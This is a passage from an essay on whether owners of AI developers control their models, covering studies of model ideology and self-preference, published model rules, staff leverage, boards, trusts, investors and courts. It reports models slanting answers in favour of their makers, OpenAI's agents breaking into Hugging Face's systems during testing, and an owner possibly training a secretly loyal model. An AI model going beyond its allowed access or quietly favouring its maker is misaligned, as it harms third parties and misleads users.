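One chatbot with an unusually outspoken owner is too little evidence to answer the question for models in general. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, compared 19 models from around the world. They asked each model to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. Then, in a fresh conversation, they showed the model each of its descriptions and asked how favourable the writer seemed to be towards the figure.

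A single axis, running from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, accounted for 55% of the variation in the ratings. American models answering in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians more favourably than Chinese models answering in Chinese did. Among the American models, Google's Gemini gave higher ratings to figures associated with inclusion and sustainability, and Grok to those associated with national sovereignty.

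That fits the companies' reputations. However, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models resembled Musk's Grok, though he owned neither company and was suing OpenAI at the time. Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify causes, and they use "creators" to mean companies and regions rather than individual owners.

In a newer study, *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a Swiss voting questionnaire. They all landed in one narrow area left of the centre of the Swiss parliament, and a model's country of origin did not predict its position. Barmettler then asked flagship models to vote on 48 real Swiss referendums. Grok 4.20 voted No on 45, rejecting 91% of the progressive proposals and 94% of the conservative ones. This looks like a bias against change rather than a reflection of Musk's politics. A model's questionnaire answers also did not predict which way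 it leaned in the referendums, so a single political test is weak evidence about anyone's influence.

In their own experiment, Finke and Casper tested whether models go easy on the company that made them, which is closer to an owner's interests. They registered their method in advance, then asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 differently worded prompts. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were more favourable about their own maker's controversies, a result that would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 times. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no clear sign of this.

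xAI's models had an estimated bias of 0.15. A score of 1 would mean that a model always defended its maker and always condemned the others, and zero would mean equal treatment. The bias is real but mild enough that someone reading a single answer would probably miss it.

These results don't match the pattern of ownership. Musk and Liang personally control xAI and DeepSeek, but Zuckerberg also personally controls Meta, whose models passed. Anthropic and OpenAI have no single controlling owner, and their models failed.

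The bias may also arise without anyone's instructions. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers told models, truthfully or falsely, which company had made them. The models preferred whichever company they were told had made them by more than one standard deviation, a large effect. But not all models show this preference in every test. *Value Leakage* (2026) had models read posts tagged with different companies' names, then estimate the chance that language models would lead to AGI by 2035. GPT-5.5 gave OpenAI no advantage, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a slightly lower estimate when the tag was Google.

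None of this research found an owner deliberately tuning a model's politics. That is only mildly reassuring, because the Grok incidents became public through crude changes that were easy to notice. An owner with months to spare and cooperative staff could filter the training data, reward slightly different answers or, at the extreme, try to train the model to be secretly loyal to him. Outsiders would need a study like Finke and Casper's to detect even a mild slant, and they still couldn't tell whether it was deliberate.

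But steering a model's average opinion is much easier than controlling everything it does. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, which presumably nobody at OpenAI wanted. In their second step, the critics are right that owners have more influence over models than anyone outside the company, but wrong if they mean that models reliably do what owners want.

### Published rules

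Some developers publish the rules they want their models to follow. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026 and used in training, asks Claude not to "privilege Anthropic's interests in deciding how to help users". It also asks Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. A separate rule, which no instruction can override, forbids Claude to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the armed forces or the economy. OpenAI's Model Spec, a similar document, forbids its models to steer users towards an agenda of their own, including by "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints".

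Publishing a model's rules makes them harder to change quietly. If Anthropic deleted the words that apply the rule to itself, anyone with an old copy could spot the difference and ask why. Outsiders can also test published rules. Because people could read Grok 4's prompt, they could establish that it contained no order to consult Musk.

But Grok consulted him anyway, and a model can break a published rule just as easily as it can pick up an unwritten one. Claude and OpenAI's models went easier on their makers in Finke and Casper's tests, despite both documents. A company can also add unpublished text, and nobody outside xAI knows what was in those 1,240 extra tokens. Anthropic's constitution covers only the models the company offers for general use, not specialised models it trains for other purposes.

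Anthropic also wrote the constitution and can rewrite it. In the current version, Anthropic asks Claude not to resist retraining or shutdown, even if the company is behaving very badly, because it can't yet be sure that Claude's values are sound. A Claude that followed the constitution perfectly would refuse to help Anthropic seize power, but it would not stop the company from training a replacement that would help.

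## Do employees limit what an owner can do?

An owner who wanted a replacement model that would do something outrageous would need engineers to train it and colleagues to keep quiet about it. These employees could refuse, and if enough did, controlling the company would not mean controlling its models, so the critics' argument would fail at its second step.

### Why executives need their staff

*Researchers United?*, an early 2025 Brookings essay by a venture capitalist, explains the staff's power by supply and demand. Thousands of people could do most jobs at an ordinary software company, but an AI expert told the essayist that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. That number has grown, but a doctorate takes years, so a developer that loses its best researchers can't quickly replace them. Rivals would hire those researchers at once, or they could start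 a rival company, as the researchers who left OpenAI to found Anthropic did.

Pay is a rough measure of how much companies fear losing top researchers. According to the essay, standout researchers received packages of $5 million or more a year. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that competition drove the highest packages into the hundreds of millions during 2025. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to put safety first and accept regulation if they want to keep their top researchers.

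Staff can also speak out. They see alarming test results before anyone outside does, and a journalist or regulator will usually listen to them. A sensible chief executive anticipates this and avoids giving orders that would cause a revolt, so staff may limit an owner most when there is no visible conflict. Their influence is therefore hard to measure, because staff who stay quiet may be powerful, contented or frightened.

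Staff can restrain an owner only if they want something different from what the owner wants and losing them would hurt the company more than giving in. The Brookings essay concedes that perhaps no employee acting alone could stop the release of a risky model. Executives control the budgets, and some employees have resigned after finding they could not change their company's direction, though the essayist expects that replacements will often share the ideas of those who left.

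### Google and Project Maven

Google employees won the best-known early victory in 2018, over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 of them, only about 5% of the workforce, signed a letter asking the company to leave the project and promise never to build technology for war. About a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract, and it then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

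The contract was tiny by Google's standards, so giving in cost the company little. The concession was also temporary, because Google removed the promise about weapons from its principles in February 2025, less than seven years after making it.

Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting those limits. The letter accused officials of trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The signatories had identified a weakness in their own position, because refusing work achieves little if a rival's staff will do it. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, and people still disagree about whether the terms preserve the limits Anthropic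 wanted.

### The OpenAI crisis of November 2023

The largest staff revolt at an AI developer was in defence of a chief executive. On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors made the decision:

- Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist
- Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora
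- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur
- Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University

The directors also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company the same day. They had the legal authority to do all of this, but they gave the staff almost no explanation.

Some of their reasons came out under oath in 2026, during Musk's lawsuit. Fortune (2026) reported that Toner described a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. Sutskever confirmed that he had written the board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another.

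Altman spent the weekend negotiating to come back. On Sunday night the board instead appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest backer, then promised to hire Altman, Brockman and any other employee who wanted to join them. By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees, or 97%, had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), the employees alleged in the letter that the directors had said allowing OpenAI to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. Sutskever also signed, and he testified in 2026 that he had been trying to save the company from destruction.

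Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board, and Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers joined it. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back at first, and Altman accepted an investigation. In March 2024 it concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board.

OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023 and agreed to reinstate him less than five days later, after most employees signed a letter threatening to resign. This is the best evidence that staff can overrule the people in charge, because the directors held all the formal power. Noam Brown, a researcher who signed the letter, wrote that without Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, there would be "no OpenAI left to govern".

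But the staff used that power to protect a chief executive from the only body that could dismiss him. This challenges the view that employees are a check on the boss, because loyal staff make a boss harder to restrain.

Money partly explains why employees signed the open letter. They were about to sell some of their shares to Thrive Capital, an investment firm, at an $86 billion valuation of OpenAI. Shontell (2023) wrote in *The OpenAI saga is far from over* that the deal was "as good as dead" without Altman, and it went ahead after he returned. One employee told Business Insider that Altman was "not the best CEO" but that "millions and millions of dollars and equity are at stake", a remark repeated in DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*. Wccftech reports that some employees also felt pressure to sign. But the 97% of the workforce who signed probably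 had other reasons too. The board had taken a drastic step and would not explain it, and many people feared that the company would collapse.

The staff also had help from investors and Microsoft. Shontell understood that one of OpenAI's investors had helped draft the letter, and other investors were considering suing the board. Microsoft's offer made the threat to leave believable, though its promise to match salaries was only verbal and may not have covered the shares people would lose. A former employee later called the threat "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". But according to Courthouse News, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he had worried about a mass departure and wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from founding a new company or joining Google or Musk.

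So in 2023 the employees' loyalty and savings both gave them reason to act as they did, and one of the world's richest companies backed them. Employees who wanted to stop their boss from doing something profitable would probably have neither the financial motive nor the corporate backing, and they might not be motivated by loyalty either.

### Brockman's donation

In 2026 OpenAI's staff challenged Greg Brockman, who had come back with Altman and was now the company's president, over his political donations. He and his wife Anna had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that backs candidates who favour the AI industry. Super PACs are American political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. The group had said the couple would give another $25 million in 2026. Some OpenAI employees saw the donations as an attempt by the company's leaders to block AI regulation,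 according to Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*.

The OpenAI employees who wanted Brockman to stop his political donations had no formal say over what he did with his own money. They could criticise him, inside the company and in public, and fund his opponents. Brockman opposed Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress in New York who defended the right of states to regulate AI. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, found that the biggest donors among OpenAI's employees gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and to groups supporting him.

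According to *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, showed employees a draft blog post about OpenAI's politics on 1 June. The published post said that no outside political group spoke for OpenAI. Ten days after it appeared, Brockman told staff on Slack that he had no plans to give more and felt "terrible" that the group had become "so much of a distraction for people here".

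Judging by Brockman's own words, the staff's anger probably mattered, though he may already have had doubts. The second payment, due by the end of March, had not come, and in May he had said he disagreed with some of the group's spending. In July a group of employees said they would put more than $200,000 into a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance. That is less than 1% of what the Brockmans had already given, so the staff achieved much more by embarrassing their president than they could have by trying to outspend him. Leading the Future also had $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, where OpenAI's employees have no influence.

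### The petition to slow down

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a saved copy of the list, lists 1,134 signatures by that evening, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Nearly a quarter of the signatories were anonymous. The number from OpenAI later reached 394.

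The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" AI development, in case the world needs to slow it. They did not ask any company to stop or slow down. They were especially worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

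Some company leaders supported the statement, so it should not be counted as a revolt. Dario Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) carried comments from OpenAI and Anthropic welcoming the statement. Executives had little reason to object, because the statement asked for somebody else to restrain all of them at once.

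The signatories made no threat, and it is hard to see what they could have threatened, since a researcher who thinks AI is moving too fast wouldn't slow it down by joining a competitor. The 394 signatories at OpenAI were also about 9% of its roughly 4,500 employees, and a company could lose that many and carry on. In 2023, 97% signed, though the two letters are not strictly comparable because nobody's job or shares depended on the later one.

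### Researchers and the law

Curi describes a wider campaign by a few elite researchers who criticise their employers on X and press them to accept regulation. Employees told Curi they had helped move OpenAI from fighting state laws to working with legislators. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill in California requiring independent audits.

OpenAI says its policy follows what it sees in its own technology. Other people close to the companies told Curi that executives were adapting to a political backlash and to the safety incidents, and that once they expected some regulation, they tried to shape it. All of these accounts could be partly true. The strongest evidence of the researchers' influence is a complaint from a source close to the Trump administration that they had "neutered" OpenAI, though a White House official called the company an incredible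 partner.

After Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon, the company's researchers complicated its attempts to reach a deal. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and publicly attacked its safety practices, and several colleagues endorsed his concerns while still working there. Staff who can endorse such criticism while employed have more freedom than employees of most companies.

### Three dismissals

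On 1 October 2026, the day after the New York Times revealed Brockman's change of mind, news broke that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said an investigation had found that "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust.

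The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, gave their own account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak's job had been to act as the technical contact for METR, an independent organisation that OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping models monitorable, meaning that people can still check what a model is doing by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts. According to the letter, board members and senior executives knew about this work, and Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

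Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. The letter says she asked for that access to be removed when she no longer needed it, but the IT department failed to act. She then accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking information about new model designs to the press.

OpenAI has not published the evidence behind its decision, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company that builds dangerous technology needs to keep some secrets, and safety employees can break rules like anyone else. But Korbak and colleagues wrote that if normal conduct one month is grounds for dismissal the next, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". That uncertainty may be enough to silence some employees.

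They asked OpenAI to honour its promise to give outside auditors ongoing access, to keep its models monitorable, and to set clear rules for working with independent safety organisations. By then they could threaten only bad publicity. OpenAI stood by the dismissals.

Employers can also discourage people from speaking in less visible ways. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies warned that "broad confidentiality agreements" kept them from voicing their concerns, according to Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter*. A month earlier, journalists revealed that OpenAI's exit papers allowed it to cancel the shares of departing employees who refused to promise not to criticise it. OpenAI dropped that condition after an outcry.

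Staff have therefore won when giving in would do little harm to their employer's business, as with a small contract, a company president's private donation or support for a state law. In 2023 they won a much bigger dispute, but they were supporting the chief executive and had investors behind them. They have not yet forced a leading developer to give up a central part of its business against its leaders' wishes.

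### When AI does the work

Even this much leverage may not last, because a company loses less when employees leave if AI can do more of their work. AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers and does a growing share of their research. According to Axios, Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80% of its code.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 researchers and needs 600 of them to keep its main project going. If 401 walk out, the project stops. If AI improves until 50 people are enough, 951 would have to walk out to stop it. Among 1,000 educated people, an owner can usually find 50 who will go along with almost anything, especially at these salaries.

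Automation could remove employees' power to limit an owner without anyone planning it. AI is cheaper than researchers who earn millions, and a company that kept its researchers out of loyalty could fall behind one that replaced them. An owner might automate research purely to save money and end up with nobody left who could refuse, much as automation could one day free a would-be dictator from depending on soldiers and officials.

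However, staff may have gained leverage even if AI writes 80% of the code. If people write one line for every four that AI writes, and the AI's lines are useless until a person has directed and checked the work, then when a programmer leaves, the company loses five times as much code as that person wrote. Staff lose this leverage only when AI can direct and check the work too.

Events in 2026 fit this better than a steady decline. Four months after Anthropic's disclosure, Curi found that elite researchers had "extraordinary influence". But their judgement is the hardest to automate, and ordinary programmers may already be in a much weaker position. If AI systems start to design their successors with little human help, the subject of the July petition, elite researchers could lose their leverage too, perhaps quickly.

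### The people who remain

A company with 50 researchers would still have 50 people who knew what it was doing. Even an employee who is easy to replace can be a whistleblower if they have seen something and are willing to report it. Sutskever's memo helped persuade a board to dismiss a chief executive, though the decision didn't last. Korbak, as METR's contact, helped outside investigators understand the Hugging Face incident, and METR published a detailed report on it in August 2026.

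But the chance that someone reports serious wrongdoing also depends on how many people know about it. Suppose each of them has a 2% chance of reporting it, whatever the others do. If 200 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. If ten people know, it is about 18%. The real difference could be larger, because an owner who needs only ten people can choose the most loyal. And a report is useful only if a court, a regulator or the public can act on it in time.

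One response is to give staff formal rights while they still have the leverage to demand them. The Brookings essay suggests that employees could press for a board representative and for works councils, elected bodies that management must inform and consult. Both are common in Germany. Staff elect half of the supervisory board at German companies with more than 2,000 employees, although the shareholders' side can win a tied vote. Such rights are rare at AI developers. OpenAI recognises no trade union, and Anthropic's special shares for employees carry votes on only a few matters.

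A director elected by the staff would have heard the case against Altman in 2023 before the board acted, and could have warned the other directors how employees would react. The board might then have explained the dismissal better, or not dismissed him at all. But such a director will tend to share the employees' loyalties and their interest in the share price. A staff seat on the board would therefore help most with dangers that employees already worry about, such as unsafe releases, and least with dangers that come from decisions that make employees rich.

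Legal rights have the advantage that they don't depend on employees being hard to replace. A works council would still be entitled to information after AI had taken over most of the research. But employees elect the council, and if the owner had cut the staff to 50 chosen people, only those 50 would vote.

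## Do boards, trusts, investors and courts limit what an owner can do?

Unlike employees, who can threaten to leave, a company's directors can dismiss the boss or cancel a product. They are legally expected to use their own judgement, but how much they restrain an owner depends largely on who appoints them and who can take them to court.

### What directors owe, and to whom

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware companies. Delaware law requires directors to inform themselves properly before they decide (the duty of care) and to put the company's interests ahead of their own (the duty of loyalty). At an ordinary company, those interests mean the shareholders' long-term financial return. Judges rarely overrule directors who meet both duties, so an ordinary company's board could hold back a profitable model and say it was protecting the company's reputation, but it could not openly give up shareholders'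 money for the good of humanity.

Directors of a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, have more freedom than those of an ordinary company. They must weigh that purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that Anthropic's directors can pursue returns for stockholders together with the interests of people the company affects and its mission to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI".

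But the law doesn't fix how much weight directors must give the mission. They comply with it if they are well informed, have no personal stake in the decision, and don't choose something no sensible person would approve. This standard protects directors who put profit ahead of safety almost as well as those who put safety first.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. At a listed company, they must own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, that is about 24,100 shares, which a rich activist could afford. Someone harmed by a model might be able to sue over the harm, but couldn't sue over the company's neglect of its mission.

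Owners can also drop a company's public-benefit mission. xAI was a public benefit corporation when Musk founded it in 2023, and CNBC later found that the company had given up that status by May 2024 without announcing it.

OpenAI's directors work under a stricter rule when they make decisions about safety and security. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed to get its restructuring approved, requires the commercial company's directors to consider only the mission in those decisions, not stockholders' financial interests. The mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Because the OpenAI Foundation is a charity, the attorneys general of California and Delaware can also go to court on the public's behalf, a role nobody has at Anthropic.

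### A dangerous model at OpenAI

Suppose OpenAI finishes a model that might help someone attack a power grid. Stokel-Walker reports that an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risk and recommends safeguards before Altman or his delegate makes the decision. Zico Kolter's Safety and Security Committee can overrule that decision, even if the model falls within OpenAI's risk thresholds.

The committee has used its power. Kolter testified in May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of OpenAI's restructuring. Kolter added that the committee's requests for more data had held up other releases, and that nobody had pushed back. This is good evidence that the committee does more than approve whatever it receives. But Kolter described requests that OpenAI agreed to, so the testimony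 doesn't show what would happen if Altman refused one. OpenAI has not said which models were delayed or why.

A veto over releases can also come too late. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during internal training and testing, before there was anything to release. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to one of the company's evaluations but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched the server and restarted the evaluations three days later.

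The committee's remit covers the development of models as well as their release, so it could have demanded a halt. However, Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings. The committee's members are part-time, and the campaigners found no sign that it had its own staff. The campaigners want tighter oversight of OpenAI, so they have a reason to stress these gaps, but the company could easily answer them by publishing what the committee knew. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, added to their concerns when he testified that the commercial company "ensures safety" and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization".

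The Foundation's other power is to remove the commercial company's directors, but the overlap between the boards weakens it. Until September 2026, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the commercial board, so the directors would mostly have been removing themselves. In July OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

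The memorandum gave OpenAI a year to add a second director who served only on the Foundation's board. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a similar condition. Paul Christiano's appointment in September, about a month before the deadline, seems to meet this requirement. Christiano once led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend, and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. He is well placed to spot a bad safety decision, but he and Kolter can't outvote the directors who sit on both boards.

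The Foundation could also give its power away. It controls the commercial company only while it holds a special class of stock, and the California Attorney General's memorandum lets the Foundation's own board decide whether to keep that stock. The board must give 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or a change to the company's mission. The attorney general can then hire experts at the Foundation's expense and go to court in San Francisco, but the memorandum gives him no explicit veto. OpenAI did not reply when journalists asked what would protect the Foundation's independence, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

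### The same model at Anthropic

At Anthropic the decision would stay closer to the founders. Under the scaling policy Anthropic used in 2025, staff wrote reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, and the final decision was made by Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan, who is also a founder.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust cannot directly halt a release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus denies trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise the company, and elect and remove four of its seven directors. If Amodei wanted to release the dangerous model, the trustees would have to persuade their directors to overrule him and replace any who refused, which could take longer than the release.

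The board has a safety and risk committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, its members in October were Vas Narasimhan, who heads the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. But Kevin Frazier noted that the prospectus has no explicit rule requiring dangerous models to be referred to the board.

The trust has used its power to appoint directors. The blog post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists three sitting directors whom the trust chose: Narasimhan, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and Liddell, whose appointment by the trust was inferred by elimination. There is no public record of the trust removing a director.

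Jay Kreps resigned from the board in May 2026, and by 7 October the trust had not replaced him. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by other shareholders, two of whom were the Amodeis. So for more than four months, the trust was entitled to choose a majority of the board but had not done so. Under the company's charter at the time, the chief executive could break a tied vote unless he had a conflict of interest, so he could have decided the matter if the board had split evenly over a risky release. He presumably could not have broken a tie over his own dismissal, but three votes out of six would not have been enough to dismiss him.

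The trustees choose their own successors "in consultation with Anthropic", as Anthropic put it when Richard Fontaine joined. This protects the trust from shareholders who want higher profits, but it also means nobody outside the company and the trust has a say in who is chosen. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body with expertise in AI safety, among other fields, but none of the four trustees in October was known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, which is a problem if its job is to recognise a dangerous model that the company's own experts think is fine.

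Critics have long suspected that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust would lose any serious dispute. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust under terms that Anthropic had not published. In October, loops searched the charter and found no such override. Converting the trust's special share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent. Any override therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was still secret.

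The override Mowshowitz found in the prospectus three weeks later requires both the founders and the employees to agree. Needing the employees' agreement would be little protection in a crisis like OpenAI's in 2023, when nearly all the staff sided with the chief executive against the board.

The founders also have some influence over the choice of directors. As a controlled company, Anthropic doesn't need to leave nominations to independent directors, and it has put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee.

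### Testing the power to say no

Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the capacity of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop it in time to change the outcome. Those people must also answer for failing to act. By this definition, a legal right to stop something is not enough. To show that it has this kind of control, a company would have to supply a named decision-maker, the date the arrangement took effect and a number that outsiders can measure. They call the power to stop "a claim, not a fact" unless someone has used it or tested it under independent observation, so the company would also have to show evidence of such use or testing.

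OpenAI comes closer to passing the test set by Rosenbacke and colleagues. Altman makes the decision, and Kolter chairs the committee that can reverse it. The memorandum dates from 27 October 2025, and the committee has formally asked for two delays. However, OpenAI lacks an independent observer. Anthropic can name Amodei as a decision-maker, but it has published no count of releases that its board or trust delayed. Rosenbacke and colleagues would accept a count of zero if it were truthful.

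Rosenbacke and colleagues' test slightly undervalues powers that nobody has had to use. A board that never acts may still deter a reckless release, just as staff can. They partly meet this objection by giving more weight to how many decisions changed after a challenge than to the number of stops. Kolter's requests for more data would count. A company could also run a drill in which the committee orders a halt and an outsider times how long staff take to carry it out.

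They also claim that at most developers an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. OpenAI is a partial exception because the attorneys general can sue to enforce its charitable purpose. But they would first have to learn that something was wrong, and the memorandum provides only for meetings with the company's senior staff, held quarterly or more often if needed.

A chief executive who resists is much harder to stop. Only four directors are known to have used their formal powers against the head of OpenAI or Anthropic. They dismissed Sam Altman from OpenAI in November 2023, and three of them lost their seats within a week. Since then, OpenAI's committee has delayed models with the company's cooperation and Anthropic's trust has appointed directors, but neither body has publicly opposed a chief executive and won.

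As the critics would expect, the checks are weaker at SpaceX and Meta, where one wealthy owner holds most of the votes, than at OpenAI and Anthropic. The directors of SpaceX and Meta owe their seats to the person they are supposed to supervise, and neither company has a trust or a charity above the board.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Courts can in principle overrule any board. In 2024 Musk, who gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, asked a court to overrule OpenAI's. He accused Altman, Brockman and the company of turning a charity into a business that enriched its insiders, and Microsoft of helping them. By the trial in spring 2026 he was seeking about $150 billion, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026).

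The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so he got no remedy and OpenAI kept its new structure. He could get a ruling on the substance of his claims only if an appeals court first overturned that finding.

The timing of the case is a stronger reason to doubt that courts will prevent a change of control. In March 2025 the judge declined to freeze OpenAI's restructuring while the lawsuit continued. The company completed the restructuring that October, seven months before the jury reached a verdict. If Musk had won, the court would have had to take apart a company in which investors had already put tens of billions of dollars. Few other people could have paid for the case, and Musk had a motive besides protecting the charity because he ran a competitor.

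The attorneys general got more than Musk did because they acted before the deal closed. OpenAI needed them not to object, and made 20 concessions. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit lawyer, told Stokel-Walker that an earlier plan would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants, with little control over the business. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) described the outcome as still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, but "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal.

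Musk's lawsuit did help in one way, by putting OpenAI's directors under oath. Without the lawsuit, the public would not know that Kolter's committee had ever delayed a model.

### What investors can do without the votes

Investors who can't outvote a founder can still sell their shares. But selling on the stock market takes no money out of the company, because another investor pays for the shares. It hurts the founders only if enough people sell to push down the price. A lower price makes the founders poorer, reduces the value of employees' stock, and means the company has to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value Anthropic's stock less because of its public benefit status, so this pressure could work against safety.

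Refusing to invest in the first place is more powerful, at least when a company is short of money. Anthropic was not short of money before its listing, when Mowshowitz calculates that it had $131 billion on hand, and its cash flow was positive in the first half of 2026. But it had promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, about six times its cash. If its revenue stopped growing, it would need investors again, and they could ask for something in return.

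The clearest case of investors influencing who controls a leading AI developer is SoftBank's 2025 deal with OpenAI. SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, but the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. SoftBank had no vote on OpenAI's directors, but this condition gave them a financial reason to loosen the control of the nonprofit, which was supposed to put the mission first.

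Before the listing, holders of Anthropic's preferred stock elected one director, Yasmin Razavi, and some protections against dilution applied if she did not approve certain issues of new stock. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company then asked shareholders to approve voting control for the founders. The founders got it, and their votes now decide who fills that seat. Large investors could have held out for better terms, but a stake in a fast-growing company was probably worth more to them than the right to elect a director.

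They may not get that leverage back when the founders leave. According to KSL, once the founders' special share lapses, Anthropic's board will split into three groups serving three-year terms, so shareholders can vote on only some of the directors each year. The trust will still choose most of the directors.

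## How does ownership shape a developer's incentives?

Founders usually don't gain and lose from each decision in the same proportion as everyone else, so weak boards and powerless investors matter much more than they otherwise would. This mismatch comes more from how founders hold their wealth than from how much they have.

### Managers, shareholders and founders

In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means argued that the people who owned America's largest companies no longer controlled them. Each of the thousands of shareholders had too small a stake to bother supervising anyone, so salaried managers ran the companies.

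Michael Jensen and William Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976) explains how a manager's incentives depend on how much of the company they own. A manager who spends $1 million of company money on private flights loses the full $1 million if they own the whole company, but only $50,000 if they own 5%. The paper uses the term "agency costs" for what shareholders spend on watching a manager who owns only part of the company, what the manager spends on reassuring them, and whatever value the company still loses.

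A founder who owns 40% of a company has a strong reason not to waste its money. A founder who also holds most of the votes can ignore a bad quarter. This could help safety, because three more months of testing might reduce sales now but prevent a disaster years later. Shareholders who plan to sell within months would be affected only by the lost sales.

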